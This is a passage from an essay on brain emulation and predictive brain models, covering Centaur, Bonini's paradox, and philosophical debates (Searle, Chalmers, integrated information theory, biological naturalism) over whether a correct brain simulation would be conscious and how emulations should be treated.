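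The project also uses the phrase "digital twin" loosely. The University of Warwick describes a digital twin brain as a model of one person's brain that researchers keep updating with new measurements. A model trained on 100 people could be a starting point for such a twin, as the mouse model is for each new mouse.

### Good predictions for the wrong reasons

A model can predict well by relying on something that is only correlated with the real cause. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues made this argument about models of vision in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023). In ordinary photographs, an animal's shape and the texture of its skin go together, so a program that recognises animals by texture could predict activity in a brain that recognises them by shape.

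An artificial picture can help distinguish a model that predicts well from one that shares the brain's mechanism. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made an image of a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly called such images cats, while standard neural networks called them elephants.

Something similar may be true of sound. *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* (Mesgarani, 2026) examines AI speech models that predict brain activity well in people listening to a podcast. Simple features, such as the frequencies in the sound and the phonemes, accounted for most of their accuracy. The models had also learned something about meaning that these features could not explain, so their success was not entirely superficial.

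In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues criticise Centaur on similar grounds, saying that Binz's group did not test it severely enough to show whether it reproduces the effects that matter for psychological theories. They also found that simple changes to an experiment, or absurd instructions, made Centaur behave in wildly implausible ways, because it lacks basic human limits. They think that even if it passed more severe tests, it would be unclear what anyone had learned, since predicting something is not the same as explaining it.

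Orr, Cranford and colleagues add in *Not Even Wrong* (2025) that a theory of the mind should rule some things out. No serious theory allows people to remember an event better as time passes, or to remember long lists of words better than short ones. But if someone trained a model like Centaur on data from imaginary people whose memory worked this way, it would probably learn to predict their behavior too. Centaur has 70 billion parameters, about 7,000 for each choice it was trained on.

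This is a good argument that Centaur is not a theory, but a weaker one that the finished model is not specifically human. Binz and colleagues had Centaur predict other players' moves. It was correct 64 per cent of the time for people and 35 per cent for an artificial player, and human participants showed a similar pattern.

### What supporters of predictive models reply

One reply is that a simulator doesn't have to explain anything. Musslick (2025) compares simulated participants with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. Biologists routinely use its predictions. A psychologist could likewise use simulated participants to choose the most informative version of an experiment before recruiting anyone.

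Supporters also say that researchers should respond to misleading tests by improving them. In a response to Bowers, James DiCarlo, Daniel Yamins and colleagues argued that scientists need models that can make a prediction for any image, so that everyone can compare them on the same experiments. If a model fails on the cat with elephant skin, researchers can add that image to the tests. Tal Golan and colleagues, also replying to Bowers, argued that neural networks are a language for stating many hypotheses, so one network's failure doesn't refute the others.

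Researchers have begun to make such tests harder by using models to control neurons as well as predict them. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) describes using a model to make small changes to pictures, which pushed activity in a monkey's visual cortex towards a pattern the experimenters had chosen. The effect was weaker than the model predicted. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that leading models seemed equally good at predicting how monkey neurons respond to pictures. The models differed when researchers used each one to design images meant to make a neuron fire at 11 chosen rates, some far outside its normal range.

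Control is a better test than prediction because it takes neurons into states that are rare in the original data, where a model that relies on a coincidence is likely to fail. But successful control still doesn't show that the model's parts match the brain's. One way to test a claim about those parts is to compare the model with another that lacks them. *FlyHack* (2026), for example, compares Lappalainen's model of the fly's visual system with ordinary neural networks that have no fly wiring, including some with about the same number of adjustable values. If such a network reproduced the fly's responses equally well, the model's match to those responses would not be evidence that its wiring produces them.

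Finally, a predictive model can help people find an explanation. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Another AI model suggested that people count the positive ratings and use the best expert only to break ties. This rule fitted the data better than the original researchers' theories, but not as well as Centaur. The group then examined choices that Centaur predicted but the rule did not. In these, people chose the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A new rule that weighs both the number of positive ratings and the experts' reliability fitted as well as Centaur and is easy to understand.

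Neuroscientists have done this with neurons too. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes using a predictive model to design images and then showing them to the same living neurons. It also combines a foundation model with a wiring map and finds that neurons receiving a connection tend to tolerate more variation in an image than the neurons sending it. The explanation came from both the wiring and the predictions, so Bowers is right that prediction alone was not enough.

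### Bonini's paradox

A model with the right mechanism might not explain much either if it is too complicated. As a model of a complex system becomes more complete, it becomes harder to understand, until it is as hard to understand as the system itself. In 1971 John Dutton and William Starbuck named this problem after Charles Bonini, who had published a computer simulation of a company.

The simulated microprocessor was right about every transistor, but running it did not show Jonas and Kording how the chip worked. An emulation of a human brain would be far larger, with 86 billion neurons instead of 3,510 transistors.

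Predictive models have this problem too. Chirimuuta argued in 2021, using models of vision and movement, that models tend to provide less understanding as their predictions become more accurate. Another essay in The Transmitter illustrates the point with Newton's laws, which its author could use to explain to a nephew why pulling in his arms and legs makes him spin faster on a chair. A model with an enormous number of parameters may be impossible to summarize so briefly.

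Still, a complete model would be much easier to study than a brain. A scientist could record every neuron, replay the same moment repeatedly and remove one synapse to see what changed. Stanford Medicine (2025) notes that researchers could run millions of experiments at once on a digital copy of a mouse's visual cortex, even after the mouse had died. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, suggests studying AI models the way biologists study laboratory animals, which can be informative even though nobody designed them to explain anything.

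This kind of access would make it much faster to test simple explanations, though it isn't enough by itself, since Jonas and Kording had it too. The sensible approach is to use a complicated model to find out what happens and a simple one to explain it, as Binz's group did with the product ratings.

### Three purposes compared

Parker's idea of adequacy for purpose helps to show when a mechanism is necessary. Three purposes make very different demands:

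| Purpose | What the model has to get right | What it can leave out | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find drugs that prevent seizures | How each drug changes the chance of a seizure | Any particular person's memories | Try the drugs it recommends |
| Explain the rhythm of a lobster's stomach | Which cells cause the rhythm, and how | Most of the lobster | Block a connection in both the model and the animal |
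| Continue a person's life | That person's memories, abilities and habits, and how they learn | An explanation that people can follow | Question it, and test the method on other brains |

Suppose a company has 100 possible drugs for epilepsy, of which 10 would work. A model recommends 15 of them, and 8 of those work. The company can then find most of the useful drugs by testing only 15. It doesn't matter how the model chose them, and the tests will show which recommendations were wrong. A model trained on the effects of past drugs might do this well.

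But if a new drug acts on an ion channel that no earlier drug affected, past results will be of little use in predicting its effects. The company would do better with a model that includes that channel in the right types of cell.

A model of the lobster's rhythm should be judged by whether it shows how the rhythm is produced. One group of cells fires in bursts without outside input and inhibits two other types of cell. When a burst ends, both types recover, one sooner than the other, so the three fire in turn. A model with three cells can show this. A program trained on recordings of the rhythm might predict it more accurately without revealing which cells start it. Adding the exact strength of each synapse would not explain much more, because Prinz and colleagues found that many different settings produced a similar rhythm.

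Continuing a person is the most demanding purpose. The model needs the details of one individual, though nobody has to understand how it works. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Centaur's data largely leave out individual differences. More recording would help only up to a point. The 140 hours that Stanford plans to record from each volunteer amount to about nine waking days, and most of a person's memories would never come up in that time. A model trained only on someone's behaviour can't contain a childhood memory that they never mentioned and that never affected anything in the data. That memory, if it still exists, could only be found in the structure of their brain.

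This is also the hardest purpose to test. Friends could ask the simulation about holidays they took together, but nobody could check a memory that only the dead person had. The best evidence would be the same method working on brains where the right answer was known. Nobody has yet decoded a specific memory from a preserved brain. Carboncopies has started with an easier version of the problem by generating artificial brains in which every connection is known and challenging researchers to reconstruct them from simulated scans.

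## Would a correct simulation of a brain have a mind?

Suppose a dead woman's friends question a simulation of her for years, and it always answers as she would have. They would have good evidence that it reproduces her behaviour, but they might still wonder whether it feels anything. Searle believes that a computer could simulate everything a brain does but denies that the simulation would be conscious, and there is no contradiction in holding both views.

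Being conscious here means having experiences, such as the pain of a scraped knee or the taste of chocolate. Computational functionalism is the view that the right computational organisation is enough for consciousness. If it is true, a sufficiently detailed emulation of a human brain would be conscious. Nobody knows whether it is true, and on the main rival views, consciousness requires something that no program can supply on its own.

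### Simulated storms and simulated sums

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) saw no more reason to expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand anything than to expect a simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched. He thought that a machine must duplicate the brain's causal powers to understand, and that simulating the brain's outputs does not do this.

His main argument is a thought experiment known as the Chinese room. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a room and following English instructions for answering one set of Chinese symbols with another. The instructions are so good that people outside take his answers for a native speaker's. He is running a program but understands no Chinese, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

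He also considered a program that copies the firing at every synapse of a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined running it by opening and closing valves in a huge system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The pipes would reproduce the pattern of firing, but he thought it absurd to suppose that he and the pipes together would understand Chinese.

A common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man is only one part of the system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the instructions and do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese. But our intuitions about this case are a poor guide. At one operation a second, Searle would need about 300 billion years to work through one second of a human-scale brain simulation, and it is hard to be confident about what such a process would understand.

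The comparison with rain has a different weakness, because simulating some processes does reproduce them. A laptop simulating a pocket calculator that adds 17 and 25 actually adds the numbers and gets 42. So the comparison works only if minds are more like rain than like addition. Searle would reply that a calculator doesn't really do arithmetic either, because it doesn't understand what "42" means and its users supply the meaning.

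Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, conclude that calling something a simulation does not settle whether it is conscious. Anyone who denies that a simulated brain is conscious has to identify something that consciousness requires and the simulation lacks. This demand is fair, but Searle meets only part of it. He thinks minds depend on biology as photosynthesis does, and allows that a different chemistry might also produce them, but he does not identify which causal powers matter.

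### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The best-known argument that organisation is enough comes from Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. Two systems have the same organisation, in his sense, if their parts affect one another in the same way, at a level of detail fine enough to determine how they behave. The argument goes as follows:

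1. Suppose that a silicon copy of a person's brain has the same organisation but no experiences.
2. There is then a series of cases between the person and the copy. In the first, surgeons replace one neuron with a chip that responds to every input as the neuron would. They then replace two, and so on until no neurons remain. The organisation never changes, so the person's behaviour doesn't either.
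3. Experience must therefore either vanish suddenly at some step or fade gradually.
4. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron could wipe out a whole field of experience. No known law of nature has a jump like that.
5. If it faded, there would be someone in the middle of the series, whom Chalmers calls Joe, with faint experiences. At a basketball game, Joe sees pale pink where he used to see bright red, and hears the crowd as a distant rumble. But he still believes that the colours are vivid and the crowd is loud, because his organisation is unchanged. He is rational and paying attention, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he feels.
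6. Both possibilities are implausible, so the silicon copy probably does have experiences.

Chalmers accepts that this is not a proof. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) describes a cruder version of the argument, in which replacing one neuron makes no difference to consciousness, so replacing them all makes none. Similar reasoning would show that a single grain of sand is a heap, since removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap. Chalmers's version avoids this problem because he allows that experience might fade and objects only to what the fading would involve.

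He also argues that the copy's experiences would be the same as the person's. Suppose the copy sees blue where the person sees red. If the surgeons replace a tenth of the brain at a time, at least one of the ten steps must change the experience noticeably. They could then install the silicon version of that tenth alongside the original, with a switch between them. Each time they flipped the switch, the colour the person saw when looking at an apple would change, but the person would not notice.

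### Objections to the replacement argument

Searle thought that people in Joe's position might know what was happening to them. They would want to cry out that they were going blind, but would hear their own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain could correspond to a new belief that they were going blind, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before. This seems right, unless beliefs can change without any change in how the brain works.

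The philosopher Ned Block objects to the claim that nothing is wrong with Joe. If Joe's experiences have faded and he can't tell, his ability to observe his own experiences has failed, even though his organisation is intact. In the case of the switch, Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, finds it "not at all absurd" that introspection would miss a real change. To notice a change, a person has to compare the present with a memory, and the switch guarantees that the comparison will show no difference. Chalmers now thinks the argument about Joe is the stronger of the two.

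*How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025) describes how experience could disappear without either fading or vanishing suddenly. Halfway through the replacements, there may be no fact about whether Joe is conscious, just as there is often no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. If Joe has any experience, it is the original vivid one, so he never sees pale pink while believing it is red.

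This relies on two assumptions that Mogensen considers plausible but controversial. The first is that the boundary between being conscious and not is vague, and the second is that each experience is a single pattern of activity across much of the brain. If both are true, gradually replacing neurons with chips makes it unclear whether the pattern still counts as *brain* activity. His reply shows that someone who already holds a biological theory of consciousness can resist Chalmers's argument, but it gives no one else a reason to adopt such a theory.

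It might also be impossible to make the chips. Campero and colleagues report the philosopher Rosa Cao's argument that a silicon part may be unable to do a neuron's job, because a neuron responds to many different chemicals and constantly changes its own connections. Chalmers answers that his principle covers only systems that share the brain's organisation. That protects the principle, but if no silicon system can share that organisation, the principle doesn't imply that any silicon system would be conscious.

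Even if the argument succeeds, it may not apply to a simulation on an ordinary computer. The surgeons end up with billions of chips, physically connected as the neurons were. A supercomputer instead stores the neurons' states as numbers in memory, and its processors take turns updating them. Chalmers tries to answer this objection by imagining that tiny people replace the neurons, then take over one another's jobs and keep written records, until one person does all the work, as in Searle's room. He thinks the brain's causal organisation could survive as marks on paper, though many of his opponents would disagree.

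### Outputs, algorithm or physical medium

Campero and colleagues sort 14 objections to the idea that digital computers could be conscious, using three levels based on Marr's and a grade for how much each objection would prove. Some objections count against computational functionalism but leave digital consciousness possible, some imply that it would be hard to achieve, and some imply that it is impossible.

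Three of the objections concern inputs and outputs. They hold that consciousness requires something that no computer can calculate or that would take far too long to calculate. The evidence for uncomputable processes in the brain is weak. Anyone who accepts that a computer could correctly simulate the brain has already rejected these objections, at least about behaviour.

One of the four objections about the algorithm concerns timing. A program is a series of steps, and its definition usually leaves out how long each step takes. If someone paused a conscious program for a thousand years, would its experience stretch over that time, or would it feel nothing unusual? If only the steps matter, a conscious simulation as slow as the Fudan model would feel as if it were running at normal speed. If physical timing matters too, its experience might be very different, or it might have none. A faster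 computer would solve this problem, so timing is not an objection to digital consciousness in general.

Another objection is that the brain's processes are analogue, and that no digital approximation, however accurate, is enough for consciousness. But a computer can make its errors much smaller than the brain's own noise, so for the objection to hold, consciousness would have to depend on continuity itself rather than on anything the continuous voltages do in the brain.

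The remaining seven objections concern the physical medium. For example, Johnjoe McFadden thinks that the brain's electromagnetic field binds colours, sounds and objects into a single experience, and he predicts that conventional computers will never be conscious. A simulation could calculate how the field affects each neuron, and so get the person's behaviour right, without producing the field. On his theory, that simulation would not be conscious.

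### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, also holds that the physical machine matters. According to IIT, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a single whole, beyond what they do separately. The measure of this, called Φ (phi), depends on the causal structure of the physical system, whatever program it is running.

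Two simple circuits show how, under IIT, systems that behave alike can differ in consciousness. One has a unit that turns on when a light flashes and stays on by feeding its signal back to itself. The other has ten delay lines of different lengths instead of a loop, so signals from the last ten moments arrive together, and it turns on if any of them came from a flash. For the first ten moments, the two circuits give the same answers. But signals in the second circuit only travel forwards, and IIT gives any such system a Φ of zero. Since a forward-only circuit can reproduce any pattern of inputs and outputs, IIT implies that an unconscious system could, in principle, match the behaviour of any conscious one.

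Matching the internal steps is not enough either. Campero and colleagues reproduce an example with three networks, each made of three on-or-off units. All three count inputs, respond at the eighth, and pass through an equivalent cycle of eight overall states, but their wiring differs. According to IIT, the first network is a unified whole with a rich causal structure, the second is a whole with a simpler structure, and the third is two separate systems.

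In 2024 Findlay and colleagues applied integrated information theory (IIT) to a simple computer that runs a stored program. They found that the computer could simulate another system perfectly and still have a very different causal structure. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) treats this as evidence that a simulation can share a system's functions without sharing its experiences. If IIT is correct, the same would be true of a brain emulation on an ordinary computer, and improving the software wouldn't change that.

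Under integrated information theory (IIT), a system is assessed at the level of description where it is most integrated. A computer running a brain emulation can be described in terms of its simulated neurons, so Chalmers has asked why those neurons don't count. According to IIT, they affect one another only through the processor and memory, so Φ, the theory's measure of integration, stays low at every level.

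*Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) notes that IIT allows consciousness in systems without living tissue, so a machine whose parts were physically connected like a brain's might be conscious. A supporter of IIT could therefore hold that some silicon brains would be conscious but a supercomputer running the same model would not. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) disputes the view that digital simulations would not be conscious.

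*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* argues that theories should compete on how well they explain human consciousness. This is sensible because humans are the only case where we can be sure that consciousness is present. But in humans the brain's organisation and its physical structure always occur together, so even a theory that explained human experience very well would not have been tested on a system that has only one of them.

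### Biological views

Other researchers, such as Seth in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argue that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. According to Meditations on Digital Minds' *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, Seth is open to consciousness in machines that are "in some relevant sense alive".

It is hard to say which features of life would matter. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, replies that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. One candidate is the body's regulation of its own temperature and energy. A simulation of this process differs physically from the process itself, but *Can artificial systems become conscious?* points out that this difference alone doesn't show that biology is necessary, because the simulation might still perform the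 same function.

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru propose a position between functionalism and biological naturalism in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026). They agree that brains compute, but think they do it very differently from ordinary computers:

- **Hybrid.** Brains combine separate events, such as spikes, with continuous changes in voltages and chemicals, and each affects the other.
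- **Inseparable across scales.** There is no clean line between the brain's software and its hardware. Ion channels, dendrites, circuits and the whole brain all shape one another.
- **Limited by energy.** The need to save energy affects how the brain learns and which patterns of activity are stable.

They conclude that consciousness may require a machine that computes in this way, whatever it is made of. In their view, a digital program would not be enough, because the brain's algorithm can't be separated from the matter that carries it out.

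These are real features of brains, but they don't all count equally against simulation. Even a Hodgkin–Huxley model on a laptop combines continuous voltages with spikes. If the brain's scales are inseparable, that is a more serious problem, because the brain would lack the cut-off that any emulation, conscious or not, relies on. A model could also include the energy limits, so that simulated neurons tire when their simulated fuel runs low. Milinkovic and Aru would say that such a model only describes the limits, while a brain is subject to them. Their argument that consciousness needs the real limits is conditional: *if* consciousness depends on this kind of computation, a digital simulation may lack it.

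The views make very different demands on a simulation:

| View | Level | What a simulation has to get right | Would a perfect emulation on an ordinary computer be conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour is enough | Inputs and outputs | What the person would say and do | Yes |
| Organisation is enough (Chalmers) | Algorithm | How the brain's parts affect one another | Yes, if software can have that organisation |
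| Timing also matters | Algorithm | Organisation and speed | Only if it ran at a suitable speed |
| Integrated information theory | Physical medium | The causal structure of the machine itself | No, but brain-like hardware might be |
| Electromagnetic field theories | Physical medium | The field itself | No |
| Biological computation (Milinkovic and Aru) | Physical medium | A hybrid, multi-scale process with real energy limits | Probably not |
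| Biological naturalism (Seth) | Physical medium | Being alive in the relevant sense | Probably not |

### Why usefulness can't settle the question

A model can be adequate for one user and inadequate for another, but whether something is in pain doesn't depend on who is using it. A company that tests epilepsy drugs on a simulated patient will get the same results whether or not the patient feels the seizures.

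Even the computation a machine performs can depend on the observer. Suppose a circuit outputs 5 volts when both inputs are 5 volts and 0 volts otherwise. If an engineer reads 5 volts as 1 and 0 volts as 0, the circuit computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If the engineer swaps the labels, the same circuit computes OR, which gives 1 when either input is 1. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (Wolpert and Korbel, 2025) shows that many physical systems can be read as performing infinitely many different computations in this way.

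An engineer can choose whichever reading of a machine's voltages is more useful, but relabelling the voltages could not make anyone's pain appear or disappear. Searle made this point against functionalism, arguing that the difference between things with minds and things without them can't be "in the eye of the beholder". Kanai and Ma, who are functionalists, agree. They think a computation matters for consciousness only if its states are real distinctions within the machine that affect how it responds to disturbances. A film of a person's brain activity would show the right states in the right order, but changing one frame would not change the next, so the film would not meet this condition.

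Consciousness could be part of an emulation's purpose if someone wants their own experiences to continue in a computer. But asking the emulation would not show whether it was conscious. A correct emulation of a conscious person would insist that it was, whichever theory of consciousness was true, because the person would.

A correct simulation's reports of its feelings would still be better evidence of a mind than a language model's, because it would produce them through the same steps as the person's brain. Someone who thinks the brain's organisation is enough for a mind should take these reports as seriously as a human's, but a supporter of integrated information theory (IIT) should not if the simulation runs on an ordinary computer.

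### How should people treat an emulation?

If an emulation can suffer, how people treat it matters morally. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) discusses two mistakes people could make about AI systems in general. If they wrongly believe that a system is conscious, they may give it resources that humans and animals need, or rights that make it harder to monitor. If they wrongly believe that it isn't, they may delete, alter or punish something that can suffer, and that computers can copy and run at high speed. The second mistake is especially worrying with emulations, because they copy the brain of a creature that may well be able to suffer.

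Researchers already hope to run millions of experiments on digital copies of parts of a mouse's brain. Suppose a laboratory emulated the whole brain and ran an experiment that would hurt a real mouse on a million copies. If there were a 1 per cent chance that the copies felt pain as real mice do, the expected suffering would equal that of 10,000 real mice. People can reasonably disagree about how much weight to give such calculations, but Campero and colleagues are right that the possibility of such pain deserves attention as long as anyone still gives it some credence.

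Some precautions would be easy. The laboratory could run only as many copies as it needed, model only the relevant part of the brain, or give the emulated mice a simulated anaesthetic, if the model included the receptors that the anaesthetic acts on. These precautions would make sense even to someone who thought the emulations were probably not conscious.

An emulated person would wake up with the original person's memories and wishes, probably including a wish not to be switched off. Pausing the program and saving its state might be like putting them to sleep, and deleting every copy might be like killing them. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* takes the opposite view. But because the theories disagree so much, it would be reckless to delete an emulated person on the assumption that they had no mind.

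It may be unclear how many people a simulation contains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined dividing a running computer in two by gradually inserting insulation along its wires, so that both halves ran the same program. If the program were conscious, there might be one experience before the division and two afterwards, with no obvious moment when the second began. Someone who ran an emulation on two machines, in case one failed, might double its suffering without changing anything it said or did.

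The uncertainty would matter most to someone deciding whether to be emulated. A dying person might have little to lose by having their brain preserved and scanned, but a healthy person who chose a procedure that destroyed the brain would be risking their life on a theory of consciousness. If IIT or one of the biological views were right, the person would be gone, even though the emulation would sincerely tell their family that the procedure had worked.
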